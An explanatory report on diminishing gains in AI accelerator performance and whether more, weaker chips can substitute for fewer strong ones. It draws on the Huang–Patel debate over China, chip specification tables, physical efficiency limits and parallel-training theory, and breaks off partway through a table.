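# Diminishing Returns in Chip Performance and the Case for Scaling AI with More Hardware

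## The claim and the terms it depends on

Building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips in data centres. A developer who wants more computing can use faster chips or more of them. For decades, chips got faster so regularly that their number could matter less. As each generation becomes harder to improve, some executives and commentators argue that the number of chips will matter more, and that the advantage in AI will pass to whoever can install and power the most.

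The argument comes up most often about China, which has plentiful power but restricted access to the best chips. *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage* (Shao, 2024), published in Fortune, made an early version of it by comparing the two countries' infrastructure. China was adding more than 200 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year, against 40 in the United States, and a large new data centre in Northern Virginia could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was already saying that renewable energy gave China a better foundation for AI. Shao was more cautious, writing that quick construction might not be enough to overcome China's weakness in advanced chips.

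### Chips, formats and memory

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Most of the computation in neural networks, the programs behind current AI, is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators.

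Manufacturers state an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it performs each second. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s. The peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number: 16 in the FP16 format, eight in FP8, and four in FP4. Halving the bits typically lets a chip that supports the shorter format do about twice as many operations per second, at lower precision. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP16 speed can therefore show a fourfold gap that comes entirely from the format.

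A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The names no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer node, which packs transistors more densely and usually uses less energy per operation. Accelerators also need to get data to those transistors quickly, so they carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in layers beside the processor. If the HBM is too slow, the chip can spend much of its time waiting for data.

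A large stock of modest chips is easier to use for inference than for one very large training run. Training builds a model by running a large body of data through the chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. All the chips in a training run work on the same model, so they must keep exchanging results. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Separate requests can go to separate groups of chips, and these groups hardly need to communicate, although the chips within each group do. Chinese analysts cited by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, make a similar distinction. They see room for affordable deployment on domestic chips even as training at the frontier faces difficulties.

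### Huang and Patel, April 2026

The clearest recent argument over the claim is in *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 interview with the then head of Nvidia, the leading seller of accelerators. Patel asked whether the United States should sell AI chips to China. He was worried about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had just announced but withheld from the public because it could find serious flaws in widely used software. Patel suggested that a Chinese developer with more computing power might have built a model with that ability first.

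The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment deny Chinese factories the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features, which is why Patel described the factories as stuck at 7 nm. In January 2026 Washington began to consider, case by case, licences for Nvidia's H200, an older chip, while still barring newer generations, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A further rule requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

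Huang argued that because AI is a parallel computing problem, China could make up for weaker chips by combining four or ten times as many. Electricity would not stop it, he said, since the country had empty data centres with power already connected. Performance per watt (operations per second divided by the power a chip draws) matters greatly in the United States because energy there is scarce. Huang argued that a buyer with abundant energy has little reason to care about it and can use old chips. He added that 7 nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. This comparison overstates how advanced 7 nm chips are, because Nvidia made Hopper on a newer 5 nm-class process and used 7 nm for the preceding generation, Ampere.

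Patel doubted that China could make enough chips. He cited estimates that it had about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and asked how many advanced chips SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, could make. Huang pointed to a record year at Huawei and to China's large share of the world's "mainstream" chip production. Only the Huawei point is directly relevant. Mainstream chips go into cars and appliances, and most of the factories that make them lack the equipment to make 7 nm chips, so their spare capacity cannot readily be used for accelerators.

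They also disagreed about memory. Patel said that bandwidth often limits both training and inference, and that older HBM might be slower by almost an order of magnitude, though he admitted he did not have the numbers to hand. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and could join its chips together, as Nvidia does in its NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs so tightly that software can treat them as one machine. Huang is partly right. If a model is split evenly across ten chips, each chip reads only its own tenth, and all ten read at once, so their bandwidths add up. But the chips must then exchange partial results over links that are slower than HBM, and the traffic grows with the number of chips. How much networking helps therefore depends on the workload.

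When Patel said Huawei's 910C accelerator had "half to a third" of an H200's speed, bandwidth or memory, Huang answered that its users simply "use twice as many". Patel also worried that Nvidia would go on to 3 nm, 2 nm and 1.6 nm while Chinese factories stayed at 7 nm, so the number of old chips needed to match one new chip would keep rising. Huang did not accept that China would stay at 7 nm.

Huang had a commercial interest in this argument. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, describes him as the loudest advocate for exports to China, and if China can manage without American chips, withholding them achieves little except lost sales. Nvidia's sales to China were modest, at $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop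 selling some AI data center chips to China*. By mid-November the company had stopped these shipments, and on 12 November it announced that Huang had resigned. His interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent evidence for his statements about Chinese capacity.

The sharpest published criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who owns Nvidia shares. He objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang contradicted himself by claiming both that Nvidia's chips were far better and that China lost nothing by going without them. He also asked why powered data centres were standing empty if China had all the chips it needed. That seems the most damaging point, because empty buildings with live power connections are good evidence of abundant electricity but also suggest a shortage of chips.

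The same reasoning applies outside China. Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia might return to spare 7 nm capacity if the newest factories could not keep up with demand. Huang thought redesigning chips for an old node would be too expensive, but said he would use 7 nm "in a heartbeat" if the world could never add capacity again. Patel also observed, as thezvi recounts, that Nvidia's profit margins of about 70% mean a large customer could build a considerably worse chip of its own and still save money. Huang countered that the firms that help customers design such chips take margins of around 65% themselves.

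### Four premises

The claim needs four things to be true, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

The claim holds only if chip gains are shrinking. If each generation still brought a large improvement, a party with old chips would have to multiply its stock repeatedly to keep up. Huang put the gain from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper transistors, at 25% a year. At that rate, the required stock would double about every three years. The relevant evidence is records of chip specifications over time and the limits set by physics. The records have to separate gains in transistors from gains in number formats, packaging and software, because Huang credited these other sources with much larger leaps.

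The claim also requires that many weaker chips can replace fewer stronger ones. The theory of parallel training gives limits on how many chips can usefully share one job, and tests on working clusters measure how much speed large groups of weaker chips lose. Huang's appeal to parallelism establishes that the work can be divided, but not how far it can be divided before the chips spend more time communicating than computing.

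The claim holds only if the party with more energy can also field more hardware. Much of the quarrel between Huang and Patel was about this, although they often seemed to be arguing about chip quality. Cost and power figures show what it takes to run inefficient chips, counts of chips and data centres show who has them, and forecasts estimate how long the supply of either can keep growing. If chip production is a tighter limit than electricity, whoever controls the factories has the advantage, and surplus electricity is worth much less.

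Finally, the claim assumes that total hardware decides AI progress. Huang himself undercut this premise when he said that most advances in AI had come from algorithms. Relevant evidence includes estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the need for computing, and comparisons of developers with unequal amounts of hardware. Whether the premise holds depends largely on what "decide" means. Huang spoke of a threshold of computing, which he said China had already passed. Patel thought that any additional computing helps, because it allows a better model and more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. A threshold fits the question of whether a country can train a given model at all, but Patel's view fits better for how soon it does so and how widely it can use the model.

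### An accounting identity

A simple identity keeps these premises apart:

computing done = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for memory, for each other and for repairs. To allow for better methods, one more factor is needed:

effective compute = computing done × algorithmic efficiency

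Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a method needs to reach a given level of performance, relative to a reference date. A value of 2 means that reaching that level takes half as much computing as it did on that date.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak of one petaFLOP/s, for 100 days at 40% utilization. The total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A rival's chips are a third as fast. The figures below are invented for illustration, and every row yields the same total.

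| Chips | Peak speed of each (petaFLOP/s) | Utilization | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 40% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1/3 | 40% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1/3 | 30% | 133 |
| 4,000 | 1/3 | 30% | 100 |

Three weak chips replace one strong chip only if the larger cluster's utilization is as high as the smaller one's. If the larger cluster loses more time to communication and its utilization falls to 30%, the rival needs a third more time or 1,000 more chips. Huang's "twice as many" chips would match the stronger ones if each were half as fast and equally well used. If each is a third as fast, twice as many provide two thirds of the computing.

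Electricity enters the identity only through the number of chips, which is limited both by how many the developer can obtain and by the available power divided by the power each chip draws. If each weak chip in the last row draws 60% as much power as a strong one, the 4,000 weak chips need 2.4 times as much electricity as the strong chips. A country with spare power can supply that. But if it can obtain only 2,500 of the weak chips, it will do about 63% of the work in 100 days, and extra electricity will not make up the difference.

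Better algorithms could narrow the gap. If the rival has an algorithmic efficiency of 2 that its competitor lacks, it needs 2,000 weak chips instead of 4,000. If both sides use the improved method, each gets twice as much from its hardware and the ratio between them doesn't change. A published technique therefore narrows the gap less than a private one, even when the side with less hardware invented it.

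By Patel's rough figures, China has a tenth of the total computing power and its chips are a half to a third as fast. The same arithmetic then implies that the United States has three to five times as many chips, as well as better ones. The multiple would be smaller if American data centres hold chips faster than the H200. Still, on these figures China is some way from making up for slower chips by having more of them.

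### Counting in H100-equivalents

To compare whole companies or countries, analysts have to add up different kinds of chip. They often do so in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed. The H100's peak in FP16 is close to one petaFLOP/s, so the 3,000 weak chips in the example above count as roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the strong cluster. The count doesn't depend on utilization, so it stays the same when the weak chips run at 30% and do only three quarters of the work in the same time.

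The unit covers the first two factors of the identity, the number of chips and their peak speed, but leaves out whatever determines utilization. It omits memory, so a chip with slow HBM counts as much as one with fast HBM if their peak arithmetic speeds are equal. It also omits networking, so the count is the same whether the chips form one tightly linked system or sit in a hundred separate buildings. Finally, it omits software, even though programmers may need months to bring an unfamiliar chip near the speed they routinely get from an established one.

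American regulators use a similar measure. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for rented computing at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in the format. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory is faster and considerably larger, so 750 H200s can do more inference on a large model than 750 H100s. The two fleets still count as the same size, both under the rule and in H100-equivalents.

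## Chip records and physical limits: what each generation still adds

Engineers can make a faster accelerator by printing smaller transistors, using fewer bits for each number, putting more silicon into one package or supplying more power. Whether chip gains are shrinking depends on which of these methods one counts. Smaller transistors produced most of the gains for about forty years, and people who say that chip progress is running out usually mean the gains from smaller transistors.

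### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which is what "Moore's law" now usually means. Denser and cheaper transistors do not automatically run faster or stay cool.

Dennard scaling explains why chips once gained speed and transistors without using more power. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k, the heat per square millimetre stays constant. The energy of one switch is roughly the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to 1/k and the square of the voltage to 1/k², so a switch takes 1/k³ of the energy. The smaller transistor switches k times as often, so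 it uses 1/k² of the power, and k² as many transistors fit in the same area. With k at 1.4, a typical step between generations, a chip of the same size gained twice the transistors and 40% more speed for the same power.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could no longer fall. A transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, its leakage current drops at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts between the "off" voltage and the threshold at which it turns on. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, and each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold can raise leakage tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites work in which leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10% at 100 nm. Chipmakers later cut leakage by orders of magnitude with FinFETs, transistors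 whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. The supply voltage is still roughly 0.7 volts. In the industry's roadmap, it falls to 0.6, which would be a one-time saving of about a quarter of the switching energy.

Operations per joule, a measure of energy efficiency, doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that. Transistor density kept improving, so designers used the extra transistors for parallel work, and GPUs benefited most.

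### Wires, memory cells, heat and die size

Shrinking transistors does little to improve the wires that connect them. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of on-chip wiring stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wiring. By their rough accounting, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), moving one bit across the chip takes 600, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses as much energy as some 500 operations on it. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation at its peak, so by these figures arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the energy.

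Memory cells are another obstacle. Processors keep data they need immediately in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory whose standard cell has six closely matched transistors. Random differences between transistors matter more as they shrink, and the cells have almost stopped getting smaller. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators, a cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometres at both 5 nm and the main version of 3 nm. Moving to 3 nm therefore packs the logic more densely but hardly increases the amount of SRAM that fits beside it.

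Without Dennard scaling, denser chips are also hotter. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 draws about 0.5 watts per square millimetre of processor, counting the power of the whole package, and its Rubin chip of 2026 draws between 1.1 and 1.4. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Dylan Patel and Nishball, 2026), a hardware analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a liquid metal carries Rubin's heat from the package to the cooling plate. A layer of gold protects the lid from corrosion by the metal.

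Finally, the manufacturing process limits the size of a die. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask, or reticle, onto a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, so a single die cannot exceed 858 square millimetres. The A100 and H100 nearly fill that field. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) link this limit to Nvidia's decision to use two dies in the GPUs of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia had paired dies on one board in the 2010s, but the connection between them was relatively slow. Blackwell's custom link is fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU.

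### The energy floor

Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional chips are from the best efficiency they could reach. They considered CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, and started from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat (k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature). At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Because a reliable switch needs a good deal more, they assumed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. They also added the energy of charging the wires:

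energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per unit length × length of a wire × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate came from sampling a plausible range for each quantity many times, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central value was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

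One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At the pace since 2000, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. The floor is too distant to explain any slowdown so far, and it applies only to conventional circuits. Reversible logic, which recovers the energy of each switch, could in principle go below it. A more immediate problem is that manufacturers may not get close to the floor. In the roadmap that Ho and colleagues consulted, the spacing between transistor gates is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

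### What a new node is worth

*Defying Moore*, an article in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, gives estimates of the gains from recent nodes. The table restates them relative to 7 nm.

| | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
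| Delay | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The move from 7 to 5 nm cut power by 30% and the cost per transistor by 16%. The move to 3 nm shrank circuits by another third, but it saved no power and cut the cost per transistor by only about 4%. If a designer fills the freed area with more circuits, the chip's power rises almost in proportion. The move to 3 nm therefore helps an AI developer short of money or electricity much less than one would expect from the gain in density.

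The article also models how much of the denser logic a real workload can use. It divides the running time into shares limited by memory bandwidth, computing and latency (waiting on short, sequential steps), and applies a separate speed-up s to each:

speed-up = 1 / (bandwidth share / s_bandwidth + computing share / s_computing + latency share / s_latency)

For a large language model, computing takes 64% of the running time, latency 10% and bandwidth 26%. From 12 nm to 3 nm, computing could become 14.5 times faster, but bandwidth would stay the same because it does not depend on the node. This limits the total speedup to 2.9 times, compared with the eightfold gain that three node generations would traditionally bring. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the total speedup is only 1.45 times. Using the peak speeds and bandwidths of Nvidia's V100 and A100, the same performance model predicted that BERT, an early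 language model, would run 2.3 times as fast on the A100 as on the V100. The measured speedup was 2.1 times.

Patel worries about Chinese factories staying at 7 nm while Nvidia moves to newer processes. If nothing else changed, going from 7 nm to 3 nm transistors would make a language model run 1.45 times as fast. But Nvidia also increased memory bandwidth more than ninefold between its 7 nm A100 and its 3 nm Rubin, so the speed gap between those two accelerators is far wider.

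### Four generations in the same number format

Comparing accelerators requires care because their advertised speeds may be dense or sparse. A dense speed includes only the multiplications the chip performs, while a sparse speed also includes the multiplications by zero that it skips. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's sparse mode doubled the nominal speed if at least two of every four numbers were zero. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored this mode because forcing numbers to zero made models less accurate.

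Nvidia lists Rubin's FP4 inference speed as 50 petaFLOP/s and marks the figure as sparse; the dense figure is 35. Rubin finds zeros automatically, so the gain from sparsity depends on the data. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives both figures and puts the improvements over Blackwell at 5 and 3.5 times. The fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed.

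All speeds in the next table are dense. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte version, and the B200 is the Blackwell chip as Nvidia configures it in its GB200 system. Prices are approximate purchase prices around launch. The A100 and B200 prices are derived from the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 and each chip's performance per dollar relative to the H100, both published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

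| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC node | 7 nm | 5 nm class | 5 nm class | 3 nm |
| Processor area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | about 1,600, two dies | about 1,600, two dies |
| Transistors (billion) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| FP16 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | unsupported | 2.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
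| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Price | $12,000 | $30,000 | $37,000 | unpublished |

Dividing each column by the one before gives the gain per generation.

| Gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| FP16 speed per watt | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8–1.1 |
| FP16 speed per mm² | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| FP16 speed per transistor | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
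| FP16 speed per dollar | 1.3 | 2.0 | unknown |
| FP8 speed | – | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| FP8 speed per watt | – | 1.5 | 1.8–2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The gain in FP16 speed has fallen with each generation. At roughly two years per generation, Rubin's 1.6-fold gain amounts to 26% a year, almost exactly Huang's figure for Moore's law. FP16 speed per watt has hardly changed. The range for Rubin covers its two standard power settings, and the upper end is generous because it assumes the chip keeps its full speed at the lower setting.

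In FP8, by contrast, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, a larger step than the one before, and does about twice as much per watt. Developers have been moving their work to shorter formats. The premise of shrinking gains is wrong for those who have completed the move, at least on this record, but it holds for anyone whose training still needs 16 bits. Memory bandwidth has also been growing faster than before.

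Gains in performance per dollar depend on Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering. The H100 was three times as fast as the A100 but cost two and a half times as much, so performance per dollar rose by only about 20%. Rubin would at least match the B200's performance per dollar at prices up to about $59,000 for buyers who use FP16 and about $130,000 for those who use FP8.

### Where the gains came from

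The H100 had about the same area as the A100 and 48% more transistors, so density explains less than half of its speed-up. The rest came from design changes: Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, and raised the clock speed by about 30%. As a result, speed per transistor doubled.

Most of the B200's gain over the H100 comes from its size. It has twice the processor area, and each square millimetre is only 1.3 times as fast. It is close to two improved H100s in a single package, and it draws 70% more power than one H100. A developer who counts chips would record the gain as better hardware, although a large part of it comes from having more silicon in each chip.

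Rubin has about the same area as the B200 but 60% more transistors, thanks to the 3 nm node. Chu and colleagues attribute its 3.5-fold gain in FP8 and FP4 performance to 40% more core groups, a 25% faster clock and tensor cores that are twice as wide (1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5). The extra width helps only in FP8 and FP4. FP16 gains only from the added core groups and faster clock, which should give a 1.75-fold increase, although Nvidia's specifications show 1.6. Rubin uses 50% to 90% more power, roughly the increase expected from the node estimates for a chip that fills the space saved at 3 nm with more transistors.

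Over all three steps, FP16 speed increased almost 13-fold while power increased 4.5- to 6-fold. The chips therefore became only two to three times as efficient in that format, and the rest of the speedup came from using more power.

Huang describes a much steeper improvement. He told Patel that Nvidia had promised a 35-fold gain in energy efficiency from Hopper to Blackwell and that outside analysis later put it at 50-fold. He credited new models that spread their work over many chips, and software and networking designed for them. Based on the chip specifications, the gain per watt is only about threefold, even with Blackwell running in FP4 and Hopper in FP8. The remaining factor of 12 to 17 would have to come from the wider system, the software and the choice of workload. The full gain may be real for a particular inference service, but a vendor's comparison is weak evidence for similar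 gains in other uses of the same chips.

### The measured trends

Longer records show faster growth than Rubin's FP16 figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a constant annual growth rate to each specification. For the fastest GPU of each year, dense FP16 speed grew by 69% a year, FP16 speed per watt by 55% and memory bandwidth by 30%. Price rose by 23% a year and power by 9%.

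The fit assumes a constant growth rate, so it cannot show a slowdown. It also includes a roughly tenfold jump in 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores. Growth of 69% a year would bring a 2.85-fold gain every two years. The H100 exceeded that, the B200 fell somewhat short, and Rubin, which is too recent for the dataset, fell well short. While these gains have shrunk, power has risen by about 30% a year since the A100.

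Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise "Huang's law", the popular claim that GPUs improve far faster than Moore's law. Its usual version compares older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

The latest estimate of price-performance, from Epoch AI, divides the combined peak speed of the accelerators sold in each quarter, adjusted for number format, by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives that rate. Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced Hopper.

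Part of the later jump comes from the number format. Epoch rates chips by total processing performance, the measure used in the American export rule (peak speed times bits), which gives most chips the same score in every format. The GB300, an updated Blackwell and the best-selling chip of late 2025, is an exception because Nvidia raised its dense FP4 speed by 50% and left its FP16 speed unchanged. Epoch rates its performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200. At its FP16 speed, the GB300 would score about 1.55, less than the GB200 it replaced, and the average improvement over the whole period would be about 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

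Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and its current overview, *AI energy use*, both put the annual improvement in energy efficiency at 40%. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's specifications imply annual gains of 28% to 36% in FP8, slightly below that trend, and only 5% to 12% in FP16.

### More chips or faster chips

Developers have used more chips as well as faster ones. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They found that the FP16 performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The first record holder in their data, the American government's Summit, had 27,648 chips in 2019. The last, the Colossus system of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000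 in March 2025, about seven times as many, and each was about eight times as fast.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and it ends before Blackwell systems became common. Pilz and colleagues also found that the FP16 performance of chips in general improved by only 38% a year. The leading systems did better because their owners bought the best chips available.

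If FP16 speed per chip now grows at Rubin's 26% a year, the number of chips must double every year to sustain the 2.5-fold growth. In FP8, where Rubin's gain is 87% a year, the number of chips would have to grow by only about a third each year. A party limited to old chips would also fall behind much faster at the FP8 rate. To match a fixed number of the newest chips, it would have to double its stock every 13 months, compared with every three years at Huang's 25%.

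The growth also required much more electricity and money. Each year, power use in the leading systems doubled and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold, while energy efficiency improved by 34%, almost entirely because of better chips. Colossus needed about 1,500 watts for each 700-watt chip, including servers, networking and cooling. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts for each, with far less overhead relative to the chip's own power. If an operator achieves this, the site will do about 2.4 times as much FP16 work per watt as Colossus, a larger gain than the chips alone provide. But the plan already removes much of the overhead, which limits further gains from reducing it.

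### Which gains can be repeated

Gains from new process nodes have slowed by nearly every measure except density. Gains for the whole accelerator have slowed in FP16 but not in FP8 or memory bandwidth, because Nvidia found sources of improvement besides the process node. Whether accelerators keep improving depends on how often Nvidia can use those sources again.

Shorter number formats offer the least room for further gains. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Designers can also favour short formats by giving their circuits more of the chip, as Rubin does, but this makes the chip less suited to other uses. FP16 performance already lags, and Nvidia has cut 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, so much that by 2025 AMD's best accelerator was more than 60 times as fast at it. Once a chip does almost nothing except 4-bit and 8-bit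 arithmetic, this source of gains is exhausted.

Designers can keep moving to larger packages, at least for a while. Nvidia's early roadmap showed four full-sized dies in Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, according to Wccftech. But each extra die uses more wafer area, memory and power, so a bigger package saves more on connections between chips than on the chips themselves. Chipmakers limited to an older node can also join dies, so the method does little to preserve the lead of those with the newest node.

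Increasing a chip's power yields progressively smaller gains in performance. According to Chu and colleagues, running Rubin at its higher power setting increases the whole rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by well under 20%. Several large operators already run their GPUs below maximum power because electricity is their constraint.

Memory bandwidth can still improve, but Nvidia depends on its suppliers for that. It first announced 13 terabytes per second for Rubin, then raised the target to 22 to keep pace with AMD. Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that memory makers were struggling to reach it and expected about 20 in the first shipments. Nvidia now specifies 19.2.

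Better circuit design probably has the most room for improvement, although how much of it is usable is uncertain. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16, that is still about ten times as many transistors as the multiplier needs. *Defying Moore* argues from modelling and simulation that a sufficiently specialised 12 nm chip could outperform both the A100 and the H100. But much of the apparent waste is the memory and control circuitry that lets one chip run many kinds of program, including AI models that haven't been invented yet. A designer who removes it is betting that AI will keep using the same few operations for the years it takes to build the chip and recover its cost.

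## Theory of parallel training: how many chips can share one run

Sequential work and data exchange between chips limit how far many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones in a single training run.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the limit from sequential work in 1967. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n processors, then

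speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If s is 1%, 100 processors do the job 50 times as fast as one, and 1,000 do it 91 times as fast. No number of processors can do it more than 100 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits slow processors more than fast ones. Suppose a job would take one fast chip 1,000 hours, and one of those hours is work that can't be split among chips. A thousand fast chips finish in about two hours. Three thousand chips a third as fast get through the divisible work just as quickly, but they need three hours for the rest, so the job takes about four. Even an unlimited number of slow chips would need three hours, longer than the thousand fast ones. This example assumes that the indivisible part is computation. In AI training, much of it is delay in moving data, which a slow chip does not necessarily lengthen.

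Training contains two such sequences. The first is within each step, where the chips run a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), through the model's layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's parameters, or internal numbers. The second is the sequence of steps, since each step starts from the parameters changed in the one before.

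### Four ways to divide a step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, sort the ways of dividing this work into four.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. In this exchange, each group receives about two numbers per parameter, regardless of the batch size.

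Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips have to combine the parts in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Each chip sends little data to the next, only its output, but the later chips are idle at the start of a step until work reaches them. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into m microbatches that pass through the p stages one after another. In a simple schedule, the idle share is (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m), so eight stages are idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and 10% with 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time if there are about twice as many microbatches as stages, but it needs about twice the memory.

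Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, known as experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a hypothetical model with 96 blocks of two layers and 116 billion parameters, trained on 4 million tokens per step. Each row splits the training run into eight parts using only one method. P is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of blocks, d the model's width (here 12,288 numbers per token) and n the number of parts. The row for expert parallelism assumes a sparse model of the same width and depth.

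| Method | Numbers moved between chips per step | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 2bd(n − 1) | 0.7 trillion |
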